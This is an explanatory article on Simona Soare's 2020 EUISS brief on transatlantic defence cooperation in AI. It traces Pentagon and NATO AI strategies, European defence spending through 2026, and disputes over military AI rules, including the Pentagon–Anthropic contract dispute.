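# Simona Soare's 2020 brief "Digital Divide? Transatlantic Defence Cooperation on AI"

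## The brief and the American strategy it examined

*Digital Divide? Transatlantic Defence Cooperation on AI* is a short policy paper by Simona Soare, a researcher on defence technology, published by the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Soare examined the artificial intelligence strategy that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had made public a year earlier, and asked what it meant for Europe. Most EU countries belong to NATO, the military alliance that joins them to the United States and Canada, and their forces plan to fight beside American ones, so a change in how Americans fight becomes a European problem fairly quickly. Jacopo Scipione, a lawyer who drew on the paper soon afterwards, dates it to March 2020 in *AI and the Transatlantic Challenge*. The most recent source in Soare's footnotes is a European Commission white paper of 19 February 2020, so she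 was still writing shortly before publication.

Between 2015 and 2020, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Simona R. Soare*, Soare advised a vice-president of the European Parliament on security and defence. She also represented the Parliament in negotiations over the European Defence Fund, the EU's budget for joint military research and development. She then joined EUISS in Paris as senior associate analyst for transatlantic defence and EU-NATO cooperation. The institute was already working on AI. Its report *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence* covers a November 2019 conference on how the two organisations could cooperate in that field.

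Soare later moved to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, and then to Lancaster University. RUSI, the British defence institute where she is a senior associate fellow, lists her as Lancaster's Professor of Strategy and Technology in its profile *Dr Simona Soare*. Lancaster University's page of her 2024 activities, also titled *Dr Simona Soare*, lists her as Senior Lecturer, which may be out of date. She also co-chairs two research panels in NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, one on AI adoption and defence interoperability and the other on AI safety and assurance.

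Soare argued in 2020 that Europe had to cooperate with the United States on the digital modernisation of defence, and that old and new strains between them could open a "transatlantic digital divide". The brief's three parts cover the main elements of the Pentagon's strategy, the obstacles to carrying it out in America, and the consequences for European security. The argument depends on interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data, use each other's services and operate together. Soare considered some degree of it a precondition for America's continued commitment to defending Europe. If American forces adopted AI faster than their allies, the allies would have to become fast followers, copying or buying the technology soon after the Americans developed it, or fall behind.

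Soare also worried about deterrence, because AI might make small American units so capable that Washington could no longer justify keeping large ones in Europe. Allies might not find automated warehouses of American equipment as reassuring as American soldiers, and Soare admitted that nobody yet fully understood the effect on Russia. She also expected small allies to depend more heavily on the few countries with advanced AI. She listed this as a danger because governments that see very different amounts of information will struggle to make quick decisions together. Scipione later treated the same dependence as a possible benefit to NATO.

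The brief ends with two recommendations:

- Europeans need a strategy for military innovation, AI included, with political will, lasting funding and wider cooperation on research.
- The transatlantic partners need a common approach to governing AI, with clear interoperability metrics, standards and ethical considerations.

Each takes one sentence, with no responsible institution, budget or deadline. This falls short of Soare's own standard. Earlier in the brief, she complained that the few AI projects under Permanent Structured Cooperation, the framework in which EU countries develop military capabilities together, had no delivery deadline, and she asked for "clear progress metrics and time horizons".

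### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, approved a classified strategy in June 2018. The Pentagon released an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In that summary the Department of Defense set itself five tasks, which Soare calls pillars:

- field AI for the military's key missions;
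- build a common foundation of shared data, reusable tools and cloud services, so that units can experiment on their own;
- train and recruit a workforce;
- work with companies, universities and foreign allies;
- lead in military ethics and AI safety.

A new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was to coordinate the work.

The Department of Defense justified its urgency by pointing to rivalry with China and Russia, whose military investments in AI it described as a threat to American advantages and to the international order. It warned that without AI the United States would be left with useless legacy systems, meaning older equipment or software still in use but not designed to share data or run AI. It also predicted "eroding cohesion among allies and partners". The executive order on AI that President Trump signed the day before the strategy's release did not name China, and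 Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted that the Pentagon's language was much starker. Soare judged that China drove the strategy more than Russia did, although the summary lists the two together without ranking them. She saw the strategy as a successor to the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, an American attempt to cancel out Chinese and Russian military gains with better technology.

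For Soare, the military purpose of all this was to make multi-domain operations possible. These operations coordinate military action across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace at the same time, which depends on fast data sharing. The attacker presents the enemy with several threats at once, and responding to them exposes weaknesses elsewhere, so the attacker does not need to dominate any one domain. Commanders have to combine reports from satellites, aircraft, ships and computer networks and choose among options before the situation changes, but there is too much data for people to go through in that time. In her account, AI helps because it can sort the data and present possible courses of action to a human, who decides.

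Soare's account of multi-domain operations goes beyond the Department of Defense's public summary of its strategy, drawing on a congressional research note on Army doctrine and the defence press. The summary's own examples are more modest: analysing imagery and suggesting options to commanders, warning equipment operators of hidden dangers, predicting when parts will fail, and cutting repetitive office work. Soare acknowledged the difference when she wrote that the Pentagon was concentrating on "low-hanging AI fruit" such as logistics and maintenance.

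She also noted, correctly, that the summary does not mention NATO or the European allies. The Department of Defense wrote often of "allies and partners", promised AI that would be interoperable with theirs, and suggested staff exchanges and joint investment planning. But it did not name a single ally or explain how its forces would stay interoperable with any of them while they modernised. A public summary of a secret document is weak evidence of what American planners intended, but it was all that most European readers had.

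### Technology companies and the JEDI contract

Soare thought Europe shared three American difficulties: distrust between the military and technology companies, slow adoption of software, and the choice between spending on current and future forces. She offered little support for this parallel, since her discussion of the difficulties includes no European example.

The distrust mattered because private companies, which outspend governments on new technology, had the AI that the Pentagon wanted. The obstacles Soare listed were different working cultures, long purchasing procedures, export controls, unreliable government data and companies' suspicion of what the government would do with their products. Commercial products could also be a poor fit for military use. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) explains an example that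 Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, gave Congress in 2018. Developers of commercial search software mostly want the results it returns to be right. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images would rather accept false alarms than miss a launcher, so the same technique needs different tuning.

Soare concluded that the Pentagon's strained relationship with industry was a "critical limitation" on its plans for AI. Her main evidence was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a $10 billion contract for a cloud computing system to serve the whole Pentagon. Officials planned to host the Joint Common Foundation, a shared store of algorithms, models and data for all the armed services, on that system. The dispute over JEDI dragged on, and the Pentagon delayed the foundation.

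The Pentagon invited bids for JEDI in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in 2019, and legal challenges followed. On 6 July 2021 it cancelled the project and announced a replacement, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (CSIS, *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*). It said the contract "no longer meets the requirements", and Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that it now meant to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon. The Joint Common Foundation thus lost the cloud that officials had picked to host it.

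The JEDI delay was real, but it is odd evidence of distrust, because some of the largest American technology companies spent years wrangling over the contract, which suggests that they wanted the Pentagon's business. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, supports the argument better. In reactions to the AI strategy collected by the National Security Institute at George Mason University (NSI, 2019), the security executive Bryson Bort pointed to the Google employees who had refused to support Maven. Soare also discussed Maven, but as an example of speed.

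### How quickly the Pentagon could adopt software

The Pentagon hoped to copy the private sector's method of starting small, testing early, expanding what works and continuing to upgrade it. Soare wrote that the Pentagon was under pressure to adopt software within three months to two years, compared with an average of 7.5 years at the time.

Soare gave no source for the 7.5-year average, and the source she cited for the shorter range gives different targets. That source is a page of metrics published with *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019) by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology. The board wanted the simplest useful version of a program in service within a month for off-the-shelf applications, three months for customised commercial software, six months for specialised software on ordinary computers, and a year for software tied to special hardware,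 such as a ship's radar. It put the Pentagon's typical time at three to five years. Soare's average may measure something else, such as the time to a finished system. By either figure, the Pentagon took several times longer than its advisers wanted.

Maven showed that it could move faster. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in 2017 with a narrow task, described in CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*: using machine learning to detect and classify objects in video from drones. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw its first year and later ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it a "pathfinder" for AI across the department. Soare noted that Maven went from prototype to its first round of upgrades in under three years. (NATO later bought software that carries the Maven name.)

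She doubted, for good reasons, that other programmes would find it so easy. A quick prototype usually reaches only the unit that tested it. AI is easier to add to an F-35, a fighter with an open computer architecture, than to an F-16, which predates the digital battlefield, and American forces will keep flying both. Having many AI projects doesn't show success either, because many promising prototypes never move from development into regular purchasing. Soare also suggested that Europeans might leap ahead because they have "less legacy software to replace". She gave no source for this, and it is hard to reconcile with her own remarks about the allies' mix of old and new systems and the Soviet-era equipment that several of them still had.

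Soare relied on the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for her timeline. Tarraf and colleagues wrote RAND's assessment at the request of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and drew on 102 interviews, 59 of them inside the Pentagon. They divided military AI into three kinds and estimated when the Pentagon could expect to use each on a large scale, if it invested enough from the start.

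| Kind of AI | Examples | Expected use at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Personnel, finance and health records | Within 5 years |
| Mission-support | Project Maven, logistics planning | 5 to 10 years |
| Operational | AI in weapon systems | More than 10 years |

Soare quoted the RAND team's warning that investments in mission-support and operational AI might lead to products "only in the middle to long term", and inserted "[5-15 years]" after it. The 15-year limit is her own addition, since RAND set no upper limit on the long term. In a later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the RAND team counted these periods from 2019, which puts mission-support AI at scale between 2024 and 2029 and most operational AI after 2029.

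The estimates were a rule of thumb, and Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that individual systems could arrive sooner and that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict. They were cautious mostly because of the state of the technology in 2019. Image-recognition systems were easy to fool and needed large sets of labelled data, which might not be available on a battlefield. Testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and performed as intended. They also blamed the Pentagon for publishing a strategy with no baselines or metrics for judging progress and for giving its new AI centre too little authority and money. Soare took up the point about testing and called for a solid testing and certification framework on both sides of the Atlantic.

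### Readiness or modernisation

Readiness is the ability of units and their equipment to fight when called on. Modernisation means better equipment and technology, along with new ways of using them. The two compete for the same money, and critics accused the first Trump administration of favouring readiness and force size over modernisation. Mark Esper, the defense secretary when Soare was writing, proposed to retire ageing equipment and spend the savings on modernisation.

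AI itself could save money through predictive maintenance, in which software analyses data from an aircraft to estimate when a part will fail. Mechanics then neither replace the part too early nor wait for it to break. Soare wrote that extending this to the whole Air Force fleet would save an estimated $3-5 billion a year. She cited the 2018 annual report of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, but the unit's estimate covered more than the Air Force. The passage quoted in C4ISRNET's *A new artificial intelligence contract to keep planes flying* refers to the Defense Department and "all aircraft platforms", which would include Navy and Army aircraft.

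It was also projected from a small base. Analysts at the unit could predict 28 percent of unscheduled maintenance across six subsystems of the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane, and 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 Galaxy, a heavy transport, according to C4ISRNET's *Could these 5 projects transform defense* (2019). Those are good results for a prototype, but projecting billions of dollars a year from them assumes that the method works about as well on very different aircraft and that every service adopts it.

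Soare doubted that Esper's plan would succeed. The armed services and Congress would resist losing equipment, the November 2020 presidential election could change the next budget, and operations in the Middle East or Europe could pull money back towards buying weapons for immediate use. Even if the plan produced savings, she thought they might not be enough to compete with China and Russia unless the Pentagon spent them on research and development.

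## Spending on defence and digital technology, 2020 to 2026

Soare supported her warning of a transatlantic digital divide with four figures on European spending. Only one is about military AI, and she gave no source for it.

In the EUISS brief, Soare put the EU's share of global private equity investment in AI at 8 percent, citing a 2018 OECD paper. Most of that money went to Britain, which had just left the EU, and she estimated that the remaining members might attract only about 4 percent, roughly as much as Israel. These figures cover AI companies of every kind, so they describe the civilian economy, but they have some bearing on defence because armed forces get much of their AI from private companies.

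Soare's figure of €44.5 billion is for 2018 defence investment, which the European Defence Agency defines as spending on equipment plus research and development. It includes tanks and ships as well as software. The agency collects its figures from defence ministries and published this one in *Defence Data 2017-2018*. The United States invested €160.5 billion in 2018, 3.6 times as much, and China about €60 billion.

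The €44.5 billion includes Britain's spending. The agency had 27 members in 2018, the same number as the EU after Brexit, but its members included Britain. Denmark was in the EU but not the agency, as Agence Europe's *According to EDA, Member States spend more, but not enough* notes. The European Defence Agency's next edition, *Defence Data 2018-2019* (2021), leaves out Britain and reports that the other 26 members invested €41.4 billion in 2019, 19 percent more than in 2018. Their 2018 total was therefore about €35 billion, which means Britain accounted for more than a fifth of Soare's figure. Soare allowed for Brexit when she discussed private investment in AI, but not when she gave this figure.

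Soare also wrote that European defence research was "still decreasing", but the agency's figures show that spending on research and technology, the early part of R&D, rose from €1.6 billion in 2016 to €2.1 billion in 2018. It was still below the €3 billion spent in 2006. Spending on research that European countries funded jointly was only €153 million, a third of its 2008 level.

Soare's claim that 7 of 27 countries accounted for 90 percent of European R&D in military AI is believable, though she gives no source for it. In 2018 four of the European Defence Agency's members accounted for 85 percent of all defence research and technology spending, and eight for 96 percent, so the top seven accounted for at least 93 percent. But the agency's booklet has no separate figure for AI, and Soare's 90 percent may describe defence research in general.

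### The price of catching up

Soare put the cost of closing the gaps in digital technology and capability at $30-50 billion a year for a decade, or $300-500 billion in total. She cited a 2017 study that the Munich Security Conference's *European Defense Report* page describes as a joint project with the consultancy McKinsey and the Hertie School, a Berlin university.

Daniel Fiott took a much lower figure from the same study. His EUISS brief *Protecting Europe in the age of quantum computing and the cloud*, a companion to Soare's published in the same month, put the cost of modernising and digitising Europe's armed forces at $120-140 billion in total, or $20-30 billion a year. *Now or Never*, the study by Bachmann, Bunde and colleagues, gives the same total, about $120-140 billion, for the gap in "interconnectedness and digitization". Soare's total is two to four times as large. She cited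 one more page of the study than Fiott did, so her range may include other kinds of spending, but she did not say so.

Bachmann and colleagues estimated the cost of modernising existing equipment so that it could connect, and did not compare Europe with America. They thought Europe could afford it. They calculated that if every EU country and Norway spent 2 percent of GDP on defence, this would provide an extra $114 billion a year, enough to cover most of the gap in one year.

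Fiott pointed out that nobody even had a "concrete data picture" of how digital Europe's armed forces were. Without that data, any estimate of the gap would be partly guesswork. He suggested that governments report digital indicators in the EU's annual review of defence plans, without necessarily publishing them.

### Soare's count of digital spending in 2023

Soare later tried to supply some of the missing data in *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* (2023), which estimated how much six European countries and the United States were spending on digital technology for defence. The estimates cover office computing, military networks and cyber security as well as AI.

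| Country | Digital spending, 2022-23 ($ billion) | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 55.2 | 6.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.3 | 8.3% |
| France | 2.8-3.2 | 6.0-6.8% |
| Germany | 1.1-1.4 | 2.0-2.6% |
| Netherlands | 0.6-1.1 | 3.6-6.0% |
| Italy | 0.2-0.5 | 0.9-1.8% |
| Spain | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The six European countries together spent $10-12 billion on digital technology, and the United States spent about five times as much. Most of that difference comes from the size of the American defence budget, which was 3.7 times theirs combined. If all six had matched the American share of 6.8 percent for digital technology, the United States would still have spent nearly four times as much. Britain spent a larger share of its budget on digital technology than the United States did, and France spent about the same share. Low spending in Germany, Italy and Spain explains much of the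 remaining difference.

Soare warned that these estimates were rough. European governments don't report IT, software and digital services as separate budget lines, and it is often unclear whether their figures include maintenance. The German figure is too low because it leaves out digital projects paid for from a special fund outside the core budget. The British figure is less generous than it looks, because a 2019 estimate put the cost of replacing just six critical digital systems over ten years at $14.1 billion.

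Soare also pointed out that digital systems cost about as much to maintain as to buy, year after year. An "investment gap" that a country closes once will therefore open again, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the cost of catching up, including the one in her 2020 brief.

European forces faced technical and organisational problems as well as financial ones. They ran thousands of digital systems, most of them designed to use only their own data. Officials shared information on a need-to-know basis, whereas AI would require them to share it by default. Navies had become better at exchanging data with other navies, and air forces with other air forces, but a country's own army, navy and air force still exchanged little with each other. Many forces recorded the readiness of people and equipment by hand. One industry representative told Soare that some forces had gone ten years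 or more without security-critical updates to important systems.

Projects were also slow. According to the officials and company representatives Soare interviewed, working out the concept for a digital system took two to three years, purchasing could double or triple that, and delivery took another three or four. Some German, Italian and Spanish projects were due to run until 2030 or 2035. A system that takes a decade to complete may already be outdated when it enters service.

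Soare contrasted this with industry, where she said digital transformation takes under two years on average. The comparison is unfair to the ministries, because her source is a newspaper article about small businesses. Companies that sell to armed forces also have an interest in calling them slow, but they are not the only ones to complain. Public auditors in France, Germany, Italy and Britain had given similar warnings about ageing military systems.

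### Defence budgets after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In 2021 the European Defence Agency feared that the pandemic would lead to severe defence cuts, as the 2008 financial crisis had. Budgets rose instead, and much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) puts EU members' defence spending at €418 billion in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 after inflation. The United States spent about €920 billion.

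| | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total defence spending | €186 billion | €418 billion | €454 billion |
| Defence investment | €41.4 billion | €134 billion | €163 billion |
| R&D | about €7 billion | €17 billion | €20 billion |
| R&D as a share of defence investment | 17% | about 13% | about 12% |

The 2019 column is in 2019 prices and the others are in 2025 prices, so inflation accounts for some of the rise, as does the inclusion of Denmark in the later columns. Even after adjusting for inflation, defence investment in 2026 should be 159 percent higher than in 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *EU defence in numbers*.

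The United States still spends more than twice as much as the EU, but the agency says the gap is narrowing. EU spending on research and technology also rose, from 0.9 percent of defence budgets in 2019 to 1.6 percent in 2025, though this remains below the 2 percent target ministers agreed in 2007.

The agency itself is more pessimistic. It says that members are using the new money to fill urgent gaps in equipment, and that R&D "is not keeping pace" with those purchases. R&D's falling share of defence investment supports this. But the agency's figures don't support its conclusion that R&D has also grown more slowly than total defence spending. In 2025 R&D grew by 24 percent and total spending by 20 percent, so R&D's share of the total rose from 3.9 to 4.0 percent.

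Even that conclusion is less certain than it seems, because some countries count the cost of developing a major weapon as part of buying it, which makes their R&D spending look smaller. Several of the biggest spenders on research and technology also sent the agency no figures for 2025.

Buying equipment first is reasonable for countries that fear a war within a few years, and it doesn't necessarily make their forces less digital, since the agency's statistics count modern battlefield radios as equipment along with howitzers. The statistics don't list AI or software separately, so they can't show whether Europe is catching up in military AI. The agency reports that defence programmes make uneven use of civilian advances in AI, and that start-ups and venture capital still play a limited part in defence R&D. A few countries still do most of the research, as they did in 2018.

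### Whether Europe could afford to catch up

Soare thought the digital modernisation of Europe's forces would be "very difficult to sustain" financially, because it would cost $30 billion to $50 billion a year, more than EU members spent on all defence R&D. The comparison was correct in 2020 and still is. At the European Defence Agency's exchange rate, her range is about €26 billion to €43 billion, and the agency forecasts R&D spending of €20 billion in 2026.

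But it makes more sense to compare this cost with total defence investment than with R&D spending, because modernising existing equipment is largely a matter of buying and installing things, which governments pay for mainly out of their equipment budgets. Soare's range would have taken 58 to 97 percent of the €44.5 billion that Europeans invested in 2018, which would have been impossible to sustain. It would take 16 to 26 percent of the investment forecast for 2026, and Fiott's lower range would take 11 to 16 percent. Prices have risen since 2017, so the true shares are somewhat higher, but Europe can now afford the programme if its governments want it.

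Soare's range also looks high beside a more recent estimate. Thomas Enders and four other figures from German industry and research estimate that making Europe autonomous in defence would cost around €50 billion a year, according to Meta-Defense's *Strategic autonomy in Europe would require only 50 billion per year* (2026). That is only slightly above the top of her range, although autonomy is a much wider aim than digital modernisation. The two estimates may count costs differently, and Meta-Defense doubts that autonomy is as simple to achieve as the estimate makes it look, because several European governments have placed large orders for equipment made elsewhere.

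### European funds and national purchases

Soare recommended that Europeans adopt a strategy for military innovation, which would take more than money. The EU took a step towards one in 2021, when it endorsed a Strategic Implementation Plan for the Digitalisation of EU Forces. Soare credited the plan with an analysis of gaps, specific targets and milestones, which is close to what she had asked for. But the plan covers digitalisation in general, and AI is only one of the things digitalisation makes possible. The Strategic Compass, the EU's main defence policy document, made new technology a priority, but Soare found its investment goals "elusive". In 2023 she judged that the EU still lacked a clear understanding of how digital its members' forces were, a complaint Fiott had made three years earlier.

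The European Defence Fund, whose budget was still uncertain when Soare wrote her brief, received €8.8 billion for defence R&D. Its 2025 call for projects offered €460 million for research and €605 million for developing military capabilities. Together, these sums equal about 6 percent of what EU governments spent on defence R&D that year. The fund encourages companies from different countries to work together, so it may influence cooperation more than one would expect from its size. But Soare found in 2023 that its capability projects would not produce results until the 2030s.

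SAFE, a scheme of EU-backed loans for buying defence equipment, is far larger, at up to €150 billion. Purchases must normally involve at least two member states to qualify, which should encourage cooperation. Payments end in 2030, which favours equipment that factories can already make over technology that still needs years of research. The European Defence Agency found that only a limited number of countries had made full use of the loans and of the EU's looser rules on budget deficits.

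Members of Permanent Structured Cooperation promised to spend 20 percent of their defence budgets on investment. In 2025, 23 EU countries did so, compared with 14 members of the European Defence Agency in 2018. They also promised to buy 35 percent of their equipment jointly with other EU countries. The share was 20 percent in 2019, and the agency put it at 11 percent for 2025, based on reports from 19 countries. Gaps in reporting make the two years hard to compare, but there is no sign of progress towards the target.

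The agency says national approaches still dominate because countries do not coordinate when they buy or replace equipment. A government whose tanks are wearing out now has little reason to wait for a neighbour whose tanks will last another ten years, and the war has made waiting harder to justify. Each separate purchase can tie a country to its own equipment for decades. Bachmann and colleagues counted 17 models of battle tank in Europe and one in the United States, and estimated that European countries could save 30 percent by agreeing on requirements and buying identical products.

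Europe has found the funding Soare called for, though mostly because of Russia and mostly for equipment. It has plans for digitalisation, with milestones she thought it would miss. It has made the least progress on cooperation, which she considered necessary for the EU's own funds to produce results.

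## Rules for military AI, from shared principles to disagreement

Soare said little about ethics in her EUISS brief and did not name any of the "ethical considerations" she wanted in a common transatlantic approach. In one passage, however, she argued that if American forces used AI in operations in Europe, European governments would face legal and ethical questions and a greater risk of being drawn into an unintended conflict. She therefore thought it hard to overestimate how much Europeans needed to help write the rules for such operations.

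Soare saw three political differences that would make agreement harder. Europeans thought of AI mainly as a matter of economic competitiveness. She made a possible exception for France, citing *Not Smart Enough*, a 2019 paper by Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations on the poverty of European military thinking about AI. AI has so many civilian uses that Soare expected much to depend on the EU's regulations, industrial standards and data rules, so NATO could not settle the matter alone.

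Europeans also feared dependence, and some warned that Europe would become a "digital colony". There were calls for digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data, software and computing without depending on foreign suppliers. President Macron said that if Europe did not build its own champions in AI, others would dictate its choices. Soare added that Europeans expected American help in staying strategically relevant, which is in tension with their wish to rely on Americans less.

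The allies also disagreed about China. Washington believed it had only a short time to modernise before China caught up militarily. Europeans called China a "systemic rival", mostly in economic matters, and had few forces to send to the Pacific. Neither the EU nor NATO was prepared to call China a threat. NATO's members hardened their language in 2022, declaring that China's policies challenged their interests, security and values, but they kept the word "threat" for Russia and terrorism.

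Of the brief's points, the fear of dependence has held up best. Blockmans's *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (2026) still describes the United States and China as dominating advanced AI, cloud computing, digital platforms and semiconductors. The claim that Europeans see AI mainly in economic terms has held up less well. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes military AI as a practical question for European governments and armed forces, made more urgent by Russia's war against Ukraine.

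### Chinese surveillance technology in NATO countries

As evidence of the disagreement over China, Soare reported that 34 percent of NATO members and 48 percent of NATO's partner countries used Chinese AI surveillance technology. Some were starting to use American and Chinese AI side by side. She credited the data to NATO and to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. NATO had 29 members in 2019, so 34 percent is ten countries.

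Carnegie's 2019 index of AI surveillance covered facial recognition, camera networks for "smart cities" and policing software. The buyers are mostly police forces and city governments. The figures therefore show that public authorities in about a third of NATO countries were willing to buy sensitive technology from Chinese companies, which supports Soare's point that Europeans and Americans judged the risk differently. They don't show that any allied armed force used Chinese AI. They also count a country with one Chinese system in one city the same as a country with a national network.

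Soare cited the figures alongside Turkey's purchase of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The comparison is poor because an air defence system works in the same airspace as allied aircraft and can gather data on them, while most street cameras have no contact with military equipment. A camera overlooking a port or a railway yard, however, records the tanks passing through, and anyone who gets into the system can count them. Governments therefore have good reason to check who can reach the data, but this risk has little bearing on whether allied forces can fight together.

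### Shared principles, 2020 to 2024

In February 2020, as Soare was finishing her brief, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. That September its AI centre brought 13 countries together in the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for discussing how to apply such principles and prepare data and staff. Britain, France, Denmark, Estonia and Norway took part, as did Finland and Sweden, which were not yet in NATO, and non-European countries including Japan and Israel. Germany was not a founding member. Because the forum was outside NATO, the Americans could set it up without waiting for every ally, but it had no power to make rules.

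NATO adopted its own AI strategy in October 2021. Its members committed themselves to six principles of responsible AI, the name armed forces give to the standards and checks that their AI must meet:

- lawfulness, meaning compliance with national and international law;
- responsibility and accountability, so that a human being answers for what the system does;
- explainability and traceability, so that people can understand and review its results;
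- reliability, which calls for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life;
- governability, so that operators can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off;
- bias mitigation.

These principles closely resemble the American list but give more prominence to lawfulness and explainability. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, keeping the principles, taking account of generative AI, and calling for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Soare had wanted some form of this network four years earlier.

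The Estonian think tank ICDS points out in its 2026 brief *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence* that this agreement depended on American leadership. Europeans assumed that American policy would stay within the principles and that weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with them.

NATO has no way to ensure that its members follow the shared principles on military AI. It has few forces of its own. Its members buy the weapons, write their own rules for using force, and make joint decisions by consensus. NATO has no inspectors to examine a member's AI and no penalties for a member that falls short. A government that ignores the principles breaks a promise to its allies, who can complain.

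The principles are also general enough for allies to follow them and still disagree about when a machine may fire. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines three allies sharing one "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. One requires a human to authorise each attack, another allows automatic attacks inside an area approved beforehand, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence. All three could reasonably call their systems accountable and governable. Nobody has settled in advance who would be responsible if the shared system struck before anyone could review the decision. It might be the country whose weapon fired, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

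Oktenli proposes that each country write its rule in machine-readable form. The shared system would follow the strictest rule and record which one it applied, and exercises would test how it handles disagreements before it is used in war. This is more useful than another list of principles, but following the strictest rule can be dangerous. When missiles are incoming, waiting for the approval that the most cautious ally requires could let them land. Oktenli also admits that the problem is not yet a crisis.

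### The gap in EU law

Soare expected EU regulation to shape military AI, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states wanted this exclusion so they could keep control of national security. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the police version still has to comply. The law gives no one a right to inspect weapons, but it may influence armed forces indirectly through the civilian products they buy and adapt.

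The European Defence Agency has tried to fill part of the gap. Its 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence offers defence ministries non-binding advice on testing, standards, ethics and the role of human operators. Europe has a reputation for being stricter than the United States on AI. That reputation is deserved for civilian products, but no EU law on AI covers military use.

The GLOBSEC US Foundation also warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO and the EU. NATO's priority is for forces to work together, while the EU puts sovereignty, industry and control over critical technology first. Most of the governments involved belong to both, but if the two write separate rules, data arrangements and testing methods, allied forces may be less ready in a crisis. The foundation proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline, meaning that developers would build accountability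 into a system from the start. It says NATO and the EU have two to three years to choose between a coherent system and deeper fragmentation.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The break came from Washington on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects, each with one responsible leader and monthly progress reports. They range from AI assistants for office work to software agents that help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

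Hegseth's central claim was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend, but the strategy does not define it. Several orders follow from that claim:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
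- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to include standard "any lawful use" terms, so that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law allows.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that come from the Pentagon's own policies. It cannot waive requirements set by statute.
- Officials must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

Hegseth put the contract terms under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" on responsible AI. In the same passage, he banned models with ideological "tuning". He did not mention the ethical principles of 2020. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted the omission, but also that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had already pushed for rapid adoption of commercial AI. Hegseth differed in openly ranking speed above the concerns that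 had accompanied it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, also calls for faster adoption of AI but is more careful than Defense Secretary Hegseth's strategy. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test it rigorously, and commanders remain accountable for ensuring that its use respects civil liberties. The memorandum defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what most researchers mean by alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had been prepared to accept imperfect alignment.

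The memorandum also removed some safeguards by cancelling a 2024 national security memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had listed prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed the new memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and the effect on those weapons depends largely on the new wording. While the update was pending, Tan observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that even the meaning of "autonomous weapons" is in dispute.

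### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and its contractors.

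Both the Pentagon and the company had serious arguments. An elected government, unlike a private company, is answerable for how its forces fight. Commanders also have reason to worry about a supplier that could change or disable a system during an operation. But the company that built a model may understand its failures better than the customer does, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons is a sensible condition if the model isn't reliable enough to choose targets. A customer that dislikes such a condition can normally buy from someone else, but the Pentagon went well beyond that by calling the company a security risk.

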